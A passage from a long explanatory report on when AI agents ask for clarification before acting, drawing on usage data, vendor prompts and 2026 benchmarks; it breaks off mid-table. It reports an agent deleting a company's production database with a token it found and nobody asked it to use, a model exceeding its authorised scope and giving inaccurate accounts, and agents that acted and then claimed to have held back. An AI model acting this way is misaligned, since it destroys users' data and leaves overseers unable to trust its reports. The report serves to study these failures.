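| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
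| To get approval before acting | 11% |

If an agent asks which of three databases the user meant, it is probably clarifying a vague request, although Claude might have classified some of these questions as choices between approaches. Most of the stops had causes other than a vague request. For example, when an agent offers two ways to speed up a website, it usually knows which website the user means.

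People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% when the user changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have followed a wrong guess that a question would have prevented. Others may have concerned facts that neither side knew mattered until the work was under way, and the categories don't separate these two cases.

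Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Judging whether a question was needed requires knowing what the agent would have done without an answer and whether the user would have been happy with it. Questions an agent should have asked but didn't are even harder to count. If an agent deletes the wrong preview database and reports success, the turn looks like any other finished turn in the log, which records what the user wrote but not which database they meant.

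### What people let agents do without approval

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the rate is above 40%. Interruptions also increase, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that both interruption rates are low, since even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

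The trend doesn't prove that each user becomes more trusting. People who had a bad experience with automatic approval may have left before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting than the original group. Claude Code also requires manual approval by default, so some of the increase may come from people discovering the automatic approval setting.

Automatic approval removes permission prompts, but the model can still ask what the user meant. Those questions matter more then, because the user may otherwise see nothing before the agent acts. Watching the agent works well for file edits, since the user can stop one halfway and restore the earlier version, but poorly for a deletion that takes one command.

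In the sample of tool calls, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It found that 80% of the calls had some kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% appeared to have human involvement. The true share with human involvement is probably lower, because Claude, which classified the calls, tended to see it where there was none.

These figures support acting on the best interpretation for most calls, since most mistakes can be undone. But 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 calls, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the agents checked the target of those calls first. Human involvement was also less common on harder tasks, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

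### What vendors tell their agents

How often an agent asks depends partly on its instructions, and Anthropic gives different ones for different products. In the system prompts it published in October 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 in its chat apps, Anthropic tells Claude to address a query "even if ambiguous" before asking for clarification, and to avoid overwhelming people with more than one question per reply. This suits a chat, where Claude can write a general packing list and then ask where the person is going. The prompts don't apply to agents that developers build through Anthropic's API.

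For those developers, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers optional text that they can paste into their own system prompts, including two passages that pull in opposite directions. Anthropic's guide to one model, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, adds others:

| Optional instruction | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Act by default | Infer the most useful likely action and proceed, using tools to find missing details |
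| Don't act before instructions | If intent is ambiguous, research and recommend without changing anything |
| Pause at checkpoints | Stop for a destructive action, a real change of scope or input only the user can provide |
| Work autonomously | Proceed without asking on reversible actions that follow from the request |

The first two passages mainly concern whether the user wants any change at all. "Delete the old preview database" is a request for a change, so even the more cautious passage could let an agent go ahead unless it recognises that an unclear target also makes the user's intent ambiguous. The checkpoint instruction fits this case better. If nothing on the server shows which of three databases the user meant, only the user can provide that input, and deletion is also a destructive action.

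Anthropic wrote these passages because Fable 5 sometimes pauses for permission when it already has enough information to proceed, and sometimes does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email. For commands that delete data or change settings, Anthropic suggests telling the model to check that the evidence supports that specific action, because a problem that looks familiar may have a different cause.

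The text for autonomous work tells the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions during the task. Milco, in *Proceed Without Asking*, reports finding nearly the same text in Claude Code's system prompt on a personal computer, with manual approval on and someone at the keyboard. Claude Code quoted the paragraph when Milco asked why it kept pursuing directions nobody had approved. On a work account, the agent denied having any such instruction.

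Milco then searched the program file and found the phrase "operating autonomously" in two places. This is better evidence than the agent's own answers, but it shows only that the program contains the text. Milco believes that Claude Code adds it to the prompt only under some settings. In its guide, Anthropic recommends this wording for unattended work. The evidence that Claude Code uses it when a person is present comes from Milco's report.

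Wrongly telling an agent that nobody can answer could lead it to act when it should ask. Suppose the agent is 90% sure which database the user wants deleted. To apply the earlier cost rule, assume that deleting the wrong one costs 500, asking a question costs 10 and leaving the task undone costs 60. Acting then has an expected cost of 0.1 × 500 = 50. If the user is there to answer, asking costs 10 and is clearly better. If the agent believes the user is away, it puts the cost of asking at 10 + 60 = 70 and deletes the database instead. The text Milco quotes guards against this by telling the agent to stop for destructive actions, but this protects the user only when the agent recognises an action as destructive.

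Milco's remedy was a standing instruction telling the agent that the user is present and must be asked about every technical decision with more than one defensible answer. Like the rule it replaces, this instruction ignores the stakes, so an agent that followed it literally would ask the user about file names and the order of two harmless steps.

### Ways to ask without blocking the work

A user can also settle many questions before the agent starts. In *A Field Guide to Claude Fable*, Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar suggests asking Claude to interview the user about anything ambiguous, one question at a time, starting with the questions whose answers would change the overall design. This is an informal version of choosing questions by their value of information.

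An interview can't cover everything the agent will find later, so Shihipar tells Claude to keep a file of notes during the work. If an unexpected case forces it to depart from the plan, it takes the conservative option, records the departure and carries on. For the preview databases, the conservative option would be to delete none of the three and finish the rest of the clean-up. The user would find the open question if they read the notes.

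The harness affects whether a message reaches the user in time. For long unattended runs, Anthropic recommends a tool called `send_to_user`, which displays a message exactly as written without ending the agent's turn. An agent could use it to tell the user what it has assumed, for example "I found three old preview databases and have left them all in place". The tool returns only an acknowledgement, so a developer who wants answers has to provide a way for replies to reach the agent during the run. Anthropic found that Fable 5 rarely calls the tool unless the system prompt includes instructions on when to use it.

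Some harness features make it harder for an agent to stop. Claude Code's `/goal` command lets the user set a completion condition. After each turn, a model checks the condition, and if it isn't met, Claude starts another turn instead of returning control to the user. The goal also ends if the model judges the condition impossible, so an agent can stop when no database fits the description, though it may first search for several turns.

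A duplicated target is more awkward. Suppose the condition is "the old preview database is gone" and three databases fit that description. The model that checks the condition might judge it met if the agent deletes any one of them, but would not if the agent leaves all three in place and asks. The user can avoid this by naming the database in the condition, or by adding that the run should also end if several match.

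Developers can use a Stop hook, a script that keeps an agent's turn from ending until a check passes. If the hook checks only whether the work is finished, it also blocks an agent that stops to ask a sensible question. Anthropic's Claude Code overrides the hook after eight consecutive blocks, so the agent can't be held in a loop forever.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while the data was still missing.

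The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. In an unrelated file it found an access token that Crane had created for managing web domains, and used it to send Railway a single command that deleted the volume in nine seconds.

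Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had neither checked whether staging and production shared the volume nor read Railway's documentation. This explanation fits what happened, but the agent wrote it afterwards in answer to an accusing question, so it isn't a record of what led to the command.

The agent could have looked up which environments and services used the volume before deleting it. It could also have reported the credential mismatch and asked for a working credential, which would have left the data intact even if the agent was wrong about the storage. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, which didn't show that production depended on it. A permission prompt with the same string might not have alerted Crane either, but one that read "Delete the storage that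 production uses?" would have.

Written rules didn't stop the agent. One rule it quoted banned destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so a literal reader could conclude that the rule didn't cover it. But the agent told Crane that the deletion was far worse than the examples the rule gave.

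Several safeguards outside the model were missing or too weak. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A deletion from Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but the API the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. If it had done so earlier, Crane could have cancelled the deletion with little harm, no matter how bad the agent's guess was.

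Crane wrote that every Railway access token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, some limited to one project or environment, but conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. But Crane needed a token to manage domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to production might still have let the agent delete the service's storage. Crane therefore wants tokens limited by operation too, so that one made for managing domains can't delete anything.

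The volume's own backups were deleted with it, and the most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. Railway later recovered the data from backups it kept at another site, Tom's Hardware reported. Before then, customers arrived to collect cars and rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

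The unclear target was only part of the problem. Crane hadn't given the agent a description, such as "the old preview database", that could have matched several volumes. The agent itself decided to delete a volume and chose which one. It apparently mistook a volume that production depended on for one that only staging used. Even if the deletion had affected only staging data, nobody had authorised it.

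### GPT-6.1 Astra and authorised scope

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

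Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had seemed to be an improvement. When it came out at the start of September, OpenAI said it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Amelia Glaese, a research vice president at the company, told reporters that OpenAI had taken particular care to teach it to stay within what the user intended, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). So the next version did worse at something OpenAI had deliberately worked on. The press accounts give no failure rates, so the size of the decline is unclear.

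Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a trade-off behind the decision. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Suppose an agent doing a clean-up can't delete a preview database because its password has expired. A lazy agent gives up without saying why, and an overreaching one uses an administrator's password. A well-behaved agent requests access and continues with the rest of the clean-up.

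In that example, the agent knows exactly which database the user meant, so interpreting the request better wouldn't help. An agent can also stay within a scope that covers all three databases and still delete the wrong one. The two problems overlap when the instruction leaves the scope unclear, as when a user asks an agent to clean up a server without saying whether that includes other people's files.

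Inaccurate reporting makes both problems worse and weakens the case for acting first and stating the assumption afterwards. In the earlier example, where the agent disconnects a database and then tells the user, proceeding is worth 6.48 and asking first is worth 6.4 if the message is accurate and the user has an 80% chance of reading it. If the message correctly names the disconnected database only 80% of the time, the user's chance of catching a mistake drops to 64% and the value of proceeding falls to about 5.6. Asking first is then better, as long as the agent describes the candidate databases correctly when it asks.

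## Whether agents notice that the target is missing or not unique

An agent can ask which of three databases the user meant only if it has noticed that there are three. Six studies from 2026 offer indirect evidence on whether agents notice such problems. They record whether an agent acts, asks or stops, and some also examine what it writes along the way. But an agent that deletes the wrong database may have overlooked the other two, in which case it needs to check more thoroughly, or it may have seen all three and picked one anyway, in which case it needs a reason to stop.

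### When several targets fit

UnderSpecBench (Ji and colleagues, July 2026), a benchmark built from routine software operations, has the most detailed results on duplicated targets. Each of its 69 tasks comes in 32 wordings, for 2,208 prompts in all. The wordings combine four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of certainty about the target and two levels of potential damage.

The agents worked in isolated test environments with permission prompts turned off. After each run, a program compared the changes the agent had made with what the user had meant. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent did the intended thing and nothing else. Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness: Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code and in OpenCode, an open harness; Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex and in OpenCode; and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode. These are the pooled results:

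| | Target named uniquely | Vaguest reference |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent acted | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| Safe successes among those runs | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Wrong-target actions among those runs | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Actions beyond the intended scope among those runs | 31.4% | 87.0% |

The last two rows overlap, because an agent can hit the wrong target with a command that is also too broad. The agents held back slightly more often when the target was vague, but not nearly often enough to offset their worse guesses. Across all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing, wrong-target actions rose from about 7% to about 45% of runs.

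Describing the action vaguely hurt performance less than describing the target vaguely. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that succeeded safely fell from 50.9% with the clearest description of the action to 29.4% with the vaguest. When an instruction can refer to only one object, an agent can often work out what to do with it.

Ji and colleagues found that agents crossed at least one boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The range in their abstract, 55.8% to 67.8%, covers only the runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest overall rate mainly because it acted in 83% of its runs. When it acted, it was about as careful as the others.

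The potential damage had almost no effect on how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live one, and they acted on the wrong target equally often. This is weaker evidence of recklessness than it seems, because only the wording of the request changed and the environment stayed the same. An agent that trusted what it found on the server over the user's description would have behaved the same way in both cases.

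Agents asked questions steadily more often as the target became less certain, but there was no such steady increase as the action became vaguer. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 63% of runs at the third level of vagueness but in only 50% at the fourth, the vaguest level.

How often an agent asked depended mostly on the model. Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode and 44.5% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. The harness also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode and 31.8% in Codex. In OpenCode, it more often ended with a plan or a dry run instead of a question. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user, though they didn't test this explanation.

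Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions in the Codex harness than in OpenCode, but this didn't make it safer. It acted less often in Codex, yet it hit the wrong target in 24.3% of all runs, compared with 20.3% in OpenCode, and achieved fewer safe successes. So the extra questions didn't come in the runs where they were most needed.

### Telling clear requests from unclear ones

A fair test must also check that the agent goes ahead when the request is clear, because an agent that always stopped would never act on the wrong target. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ by a single change to the instruction, the environment or the available tools. The agent should complete one task and refuse or ask a question on the other.

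An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses. One that chose at random between acting and refusing would get both right about a quarter of the time. On tasks that change something, a program checks whether the agent took the decisive action, a language model judges whether its final message refused or asked, and the two checks have to agree.

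Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, handling 59.5% of pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4%. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1% of those they should have stopped on. Only Opus 4.7 did better on the tasks it should have stopped on than on those it should have completed.

Two of the eight kinds of problem in AgentAbstain come close to an unclear target. In one, the instruction lacks a required detail, and in the other, the requested action is ambiguous. These are the percentages of pairs that some of the models got right:

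| Model | Missing detail | Ambiguous action | All eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 33.3 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9 | 36.7 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 33.3 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.4 | 50.0 | 48.7 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1 | 53.3 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o | 43.8 | 19.2 | 33.0 |

With 30 to 39 pairs of each kind, one pair changes a score by about three points, so the small gaps mean little. But the averages for all 17 models, 51% for missing details and 39% for ambiguous actions, suggest that ambiguity is harder to catch. One likely reason is that an ambiguous request, like the one for Sarah's bonus, can still produce a complete command, with no blank field to reveal the problem.

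A single word can decide whether a target is unique. In *Don't Start What You Can't Finish*, Unlu (2026) gives a model a table with gross revenue of $120,000 and net revenue of $95,000 for the second quarter. A user who asks for the "revenue" could mean either figure, but adding "net" would make the request clear. The test had eight items with a missing detail of this sort. Under ordinary instructions, the model responded correctly to only one and mostly answered the others without asking. The sample is tiny and comes from one unnamed model, but the mistake is easy to recognise, because the model can read a plausible number straight from the table without finding out which one the user meant.

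### When no target fits

Researchers have studied missing targets less. UnderSpecBench always includes the intended object, and AgentAbstain has no category for an object that doesn't exist. The largest test of a missing target is in programming.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, took 200 real bug reports and applied the correct fix to each program before the agent started work, so the agent's instructions described a bug that no longer existed. The right response was to leave the code alone, though the agent could still add tests or comments. This situation is common, since duplicates can make up as much as 49% of bug reports.

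The five models changed the code anyway in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the program's history was available and its latest entry was the fix. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a needless change, it had usually repaired a similar problem instead of the reported one. An agent that finds no preview database and deletes `staging_copy` instead makes the same kind of substitution, though an unneeded line of code is much easier to undo than a deleted database.

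Whether an agent noticed that the bug was gone depended on what it checked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked at the program's history in 64% of the runs where it left the code alone, but in only 31% of the runs where it didn't. It was also more likely to leave the code alone if it first tried to reproduce the bug. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the history and the working test setup, the share of already-fixed programs that Sonnet left alone fell from 65% to 50%. Supplying a ready-made test for the bug raised it to 73%. Telling GPT-5.4 mini to think for longer made no significant difference. This suggests that an agent looking for the missing database would gain more from reading the deletion log than from thinking harder about the request.

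Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tried something more drastic and removed the goal itself. They took 400 moments from the middle of real runs and replaced every copy of the task description with "xxxx". The agent could still see what it had done so far, what was in front of it and which actions were available. The prompt told it to choose an action or, if it wanted clarification, ask the user a question. The runs came from ALFWorld, a simulated household; ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simple experiments; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The models took an ordinary action in these percentages of their responses:

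| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |

Whether GPT-5.6 Sol acted depended on whether the situation suggested a next step. If an agent has picked up a book and walked to a shelf, the obvious next step is to put the book on the shelf, whether or not anybody wanted it there. At moments like this in ALFWorld, the model acted in 99.7% of its responses, compared with only 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. It seems to have asked mainly when it couldn't see how to continue, which is different from not knowing what the user wanted.

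Some of these actions were reasonable. Opening a cupboard can be useful whatever the goal is, and the earlier steps came from runs with a real task, so carrying on may often have been a good guess. Buying a product is harder to defend. The experiment also removes the whole instruction, while a user whose target is missing has at least said what they want. Still, an agent that has listed the databases, backed one up and opened the deletion tool is in much the same position as the agent with the book, and it may finish the sequence without checking the request again.

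### Agents that notice and carry on

Some agents notice the problem and act anyway. When Gloaguen and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reproduce the bug before fixing it, the model recognised in 79.5% of runs that the bug was already gone. It left the code alone in only 65.5%, so in at least 14% of runs it changed the code despite recognising that there was nothing to fix.

AgentAbstain reports a similar result for problems that appear only during the work, such as conflicting records. In 74% of failures on these problems, the agent had already received the decisive information from a tool. It may not have understood the information, but in some cases it clearly had. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each sent a $500 transfer after acknowledging that the tool for verifying it was missing.

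The agents without a task description also often acknowledged that information was missing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted in 960 of its 1,000 WebShop responses, and in 920 of those it acknowledged that it lacked the user's requirements. A second model judged that all 920 actions depended on the missing details. In another case from Liu, Lin and colleagues, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that nobody had stated a goal. It then inferred that the user must want grey curtains because it had just selected grey itself, and it bought them. To guard against this kind of reasoning, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues kept CLIPS from treating its own actions as clues to the user's goal.

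GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged the missing task in under 3% of its actions. It may have noticed more often than that, but it returned very little reasoning in which to say so. Its typical analysis was about 100 characters long, compared with about 3,000 for DeepSeek.

An agent can also notice too late. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Several models cancelled the flight first, then found that they couldn't make the new booking, leaving the user with no flight at all. Across all models, the tasks that called for stopping ended in these ways:

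| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back without saying so | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The last group is small, at 115 runs, but the most dangerous, because the user has no reason to look for damage. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 behaved this way in about one in ten of the runs where they should have stopped before changing something. Runs in the second group also fail silently, but they are less harmful.

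The models in AgentAbstain were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only called for a report. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and 61.8% of the report tasks. UnderSpecBench varied the danger only through the wording of the request, while AgentAbstain compared different tasks. Neither found extra caution when the stakes were higher, and their agreement makes the result more convincing. The result also counts against the cost rule, which requires leaving an agent to weigh the stakes for itself.

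### Details the agent has no way to miss

An attentive agent can see that a server has three databases, but it may see no sign that a question about the outside world could refer to more than one thing. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* with deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations.

They first collected questions that three junior researchers had put to such an agent and then rewritten after an unsatisfactory answer. The first attempts often left out the scope of the question, its technical terms or what the person wanted from the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from the questions in three existing benchmarks. They sorted the agents' responses into three groups. An agent could *ask* for clarification, *assume* something and say so, or answer *unaware*, with no sign that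 anything was missing. The table shows the results with all these details removed, as ranges across the three benchmarks:

| Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

The answers lost between 26% and 65% of their marks when scored against the original questions. The citations that Wen and colleagues could check were about as accurate as before. A user would therefore receive a well-supported report on something slightly different from what they wanted, and checking the sources would not reveal the difference.

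Agents that stated an assumption lost more marks than agents that didn't notice the gap in three of the four conditions. Agents may have noticed the gap mainly when it was large, and those questions would have been the hardest to answer well anyway, so the result doesn't show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse.

"Unaware" is also a harsh label for some of these responses. One of the original questions asked how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches worms. The shortened version asked about "a fungus", which makes sense as a question and doesn't show that the user had one species in mind. The agent discussed several kinds of fungus, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. In other cases, the agent guessed the missing context and its score didn't fall. Nobody had told the agents that a question might be incomplete.

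So some gaps are invisible to even a careful agent, and the most it can do is state how it read the question.

### What a change of prompt does

If agents often see a problem and carry on, telling them that stopping is acceptable should help. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by adding different instructions to the bug reports. These are the percentages of already fixed programs that each model correctly left alone:

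| Added instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| Edit the code to address the task | 56.5 | 36.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, say so and change nothing | 80.5 | 88.5 |

Checking first didn't help by itself, and it made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The improvement came from telling the model it could finish the job by reporting that there was nothing to do. The same instruction didn't reduce the models' success on bugs that nobody had yet tried to fix.

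It did cause trouble when an earlier fix had failed. In 150 further cases, the program contained an inadequate fix written by a weaker model, so the agent still had work to do. Even without added instructions, Sonnet left 71% of these programs unchanged and GPT-5.4 mini 77%. With the instruction that had worked best before, the figures rose to 81% and 94%. The bugs were difficult, and the models fixed only about a quarter of them even when starting from the original code. But the agents seem to have taken a visible attempted fix as proof that the bug was gone. An agent looking for the old preview database could make the same mistake if the deletion log showed that a colleague had removed a different one.

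Unlu's test included 24 items that the model shouldn't have answered. It picked the right kind of pause on 11 of them under ordinary instructions, and on 22 when the prompt told it to choose between answering, asking for clarification, requesting access and declining. A longer checklist did not improve on this list of options. Unlu treats the results with the list as an upper limit, because the model produced its responses in a session that also contained the correct labels.

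In another version of the test, the model also had to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. In this version it never answered when it should have paused, but it chose the right kind of pause only 58% of the time, because it tended to decline when it should have asked a question or requested access. Low confidence was a sign of a problem, but it didn't show which response was needed. A user with three preview databases would have received a refusal, when a one-line question would have established which one they meant.

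Training can also make an agent more responsive to its task description, as Liu, Lin and colleagues found with small models. But most developers who build on a model can change only the prompt and the harness.

### Which models and settings the tests cover

The newest model in these studies is either GPT-5.6 Sol or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and both appear only in the test with the missing task description. The newest models in AgentAbstain are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The programming test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B. UnderSpecBench relied partly on small, cheap models, so its error rates may overstate those of the best agents at the time. Wen and colleagues left out closed research products because they couldn't inspect the products' searches.

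None of the named models is GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, and earlier trends are a poor guide to how those two would perform. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping, by 13 and 22 percentage points. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models were better at completing tasks but worse at stopping. Across individual pairs of tasks, a model that could complete one version was, if anything, slightly less likely to recognise that it should have left the other alone.

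The simulated settings also lack much of what an agent would have at work. A real company has tickets, chat messages and colleagues that might reveal which database is the old one. It may also have permission prompts, which UnderSpecBench turned off. But a real server is more cluttered than a test environment, so the second and third matching databases may be harder to find. Ji and colleagues describe their rates as a stress test of agents working alone, and don't offer them as a forecast of accidents. Their rates for safe successes, overstepping and doing nothing should also be read with care, because they should add up to 100% but come to about 120% for every combination of model and harness.

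The biggest difference between benchmarks and ordinary use is how often requests are unclear. Benchmark designers make most of their requests vague on purpose, while users often name what they want. If 2% of real requests were as vague about the target as the vaguest ones in UnderSpecBench, and agents hit the wrong target in 45% of those, there would be nine wrong-target actions for every 1,000 requests. A company might accept that rate for renaming files, but an agent that handled 1,000 deletions a month would delete the wrong thing about twice a week.

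## What questions recover and what they cost the person asked

Every question interrupts someone, so the answer has to improve the result enough to justify the interruption. Three benchmarks from 2026 estimate how much agents gain by asking. None had real people answer the questions, so they measure the gain much better than the burden on the person asked.

### What an answer restores

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from the instructions for long tasks that agents could make good progress on. The tasks came from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of online tools; TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming problems. A language model picked out the details in each set of instructions, then rated how badly the task would go without each one and how easily an agent could guess it. For example, the shortened version of a payroll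 spreadsheet task leaves out the request to calculate each employee's total earnings.

Agents then attempted each shortened task several times. Pu and colleagues called a missing detail *outcome-critical* if every attempt failed, *divergent* if the results varied, and *benign* if the agents reliably succeeded anyway. They discarded versions that had become a different but complete task, such as "find all users" in place of "find all users aged 18 to 34". That left 285 shortened tasks. This table shows the share that the models solved in at least one of three attempts, averaged across models:

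| Source of tasks | Full instructions | Details removed | Details removed, agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

On MCP-Atlas, asking recovered 29 of the 52 points lost. This is the cleanest of the three comparisons because each shortened MCP-Atlas task has its own original, while in the other two sets several shortened tasks can share the same original.

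Almost all of the recovery came from details the agents couldn't guess. On MCP-Atlas, success rose from about 10% to just over 60% on outcome-critical tasks and from 65% to 73% on divergent tasks. It stayed at 94% on benign tasks, where asking interrupted the user without improving the success rate.

Among the details removed from the tasks, those that identify an input, such as which file or record to use, are the closest to an unclear target. When one of these was missing on MCP-Atlas, asking raised success from about 40% to 76%. On TheAgentCompany, it raised success by only about one percentage point. Those tasks are harder, and an agent can sometimes find a missing file name by listing a folder. Pu and colleagues excluded requests with several valid readings, so their results apply more to details the user left out than to descriptions that fit more than one thing.

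The simulated user was unusually helpful. It was a language model that had the full original instructions and a list of the removed details, and its task was to supply exactly what was missing. A real user who types "delete the old preview database" may never have had a more exact request in mind. Real people also leave things out, as their replies to wrong plans showed in the study by Tang and colleagues. Pu and colleagues also told the agents that the task might lack critical information, which most users wouldn't think to mention. These models would probably recover less with real users.

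### How many questions an improvement takes

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 more of the 100 shortened MCP-Atlas tasks when they could ask questions. Counting all three attempts at each task, Sonnet asked about six questions for every additional task it solved and GPT-5.2 asked about 14, so a user would answer more than twice as many questions from GPT-5.2 for the same improvement.

On the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its attempts, which raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. Sonnet asked in 11% of its attempts, and its success rate stayed at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

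Pu and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent believes that questions are expensive. They added a note about the user to Sonnet's prompt and ran it on the MCP-Atlas tasks. The gain here is the increase in the average share of each task's checks that Sonnet passed:

| What the note told Sonnet | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain from asking, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
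| The user is waiting to answer; don't guess | 266 | 25.6 |
| The user is working but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| The user is very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

Without a note, Sonnet asked 62 more questions than it did for the busy user and gained another 6.6 points. For the waiting user, it asked a further 80 questions but gained only another 2.3 points, about a quarter as much per additional question.

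Sonnet was fairly good at choosing which questions to drop. It asked 0.99 questions per attempt when the missing detail was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the detail was benign and the user was busy. But when a note said the user was busy, Sonnet also dropped some questions that would have helped.

### Which gaps lead agents to ask

*AM-Bench* covers more combinations of model and harness. Each of its 48 tasks has a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran every version in four harnesses, three times each, for a total of 20,160 runs.

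Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. The researchers instead estimated what answers would have achieved. If a run contained a question, they replaced its result with the average for the same model and harness on the complete version of the task:

estimated success = average of (1 − C)J + CF

C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't. J is 1 if the run succeeded, meaning the agent finished the task without breaking any of its rules, and 0 if it failed. F is the success rate with complete instructions, which was 76.5%.

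| What was unclear | Runs with a question | Observed success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
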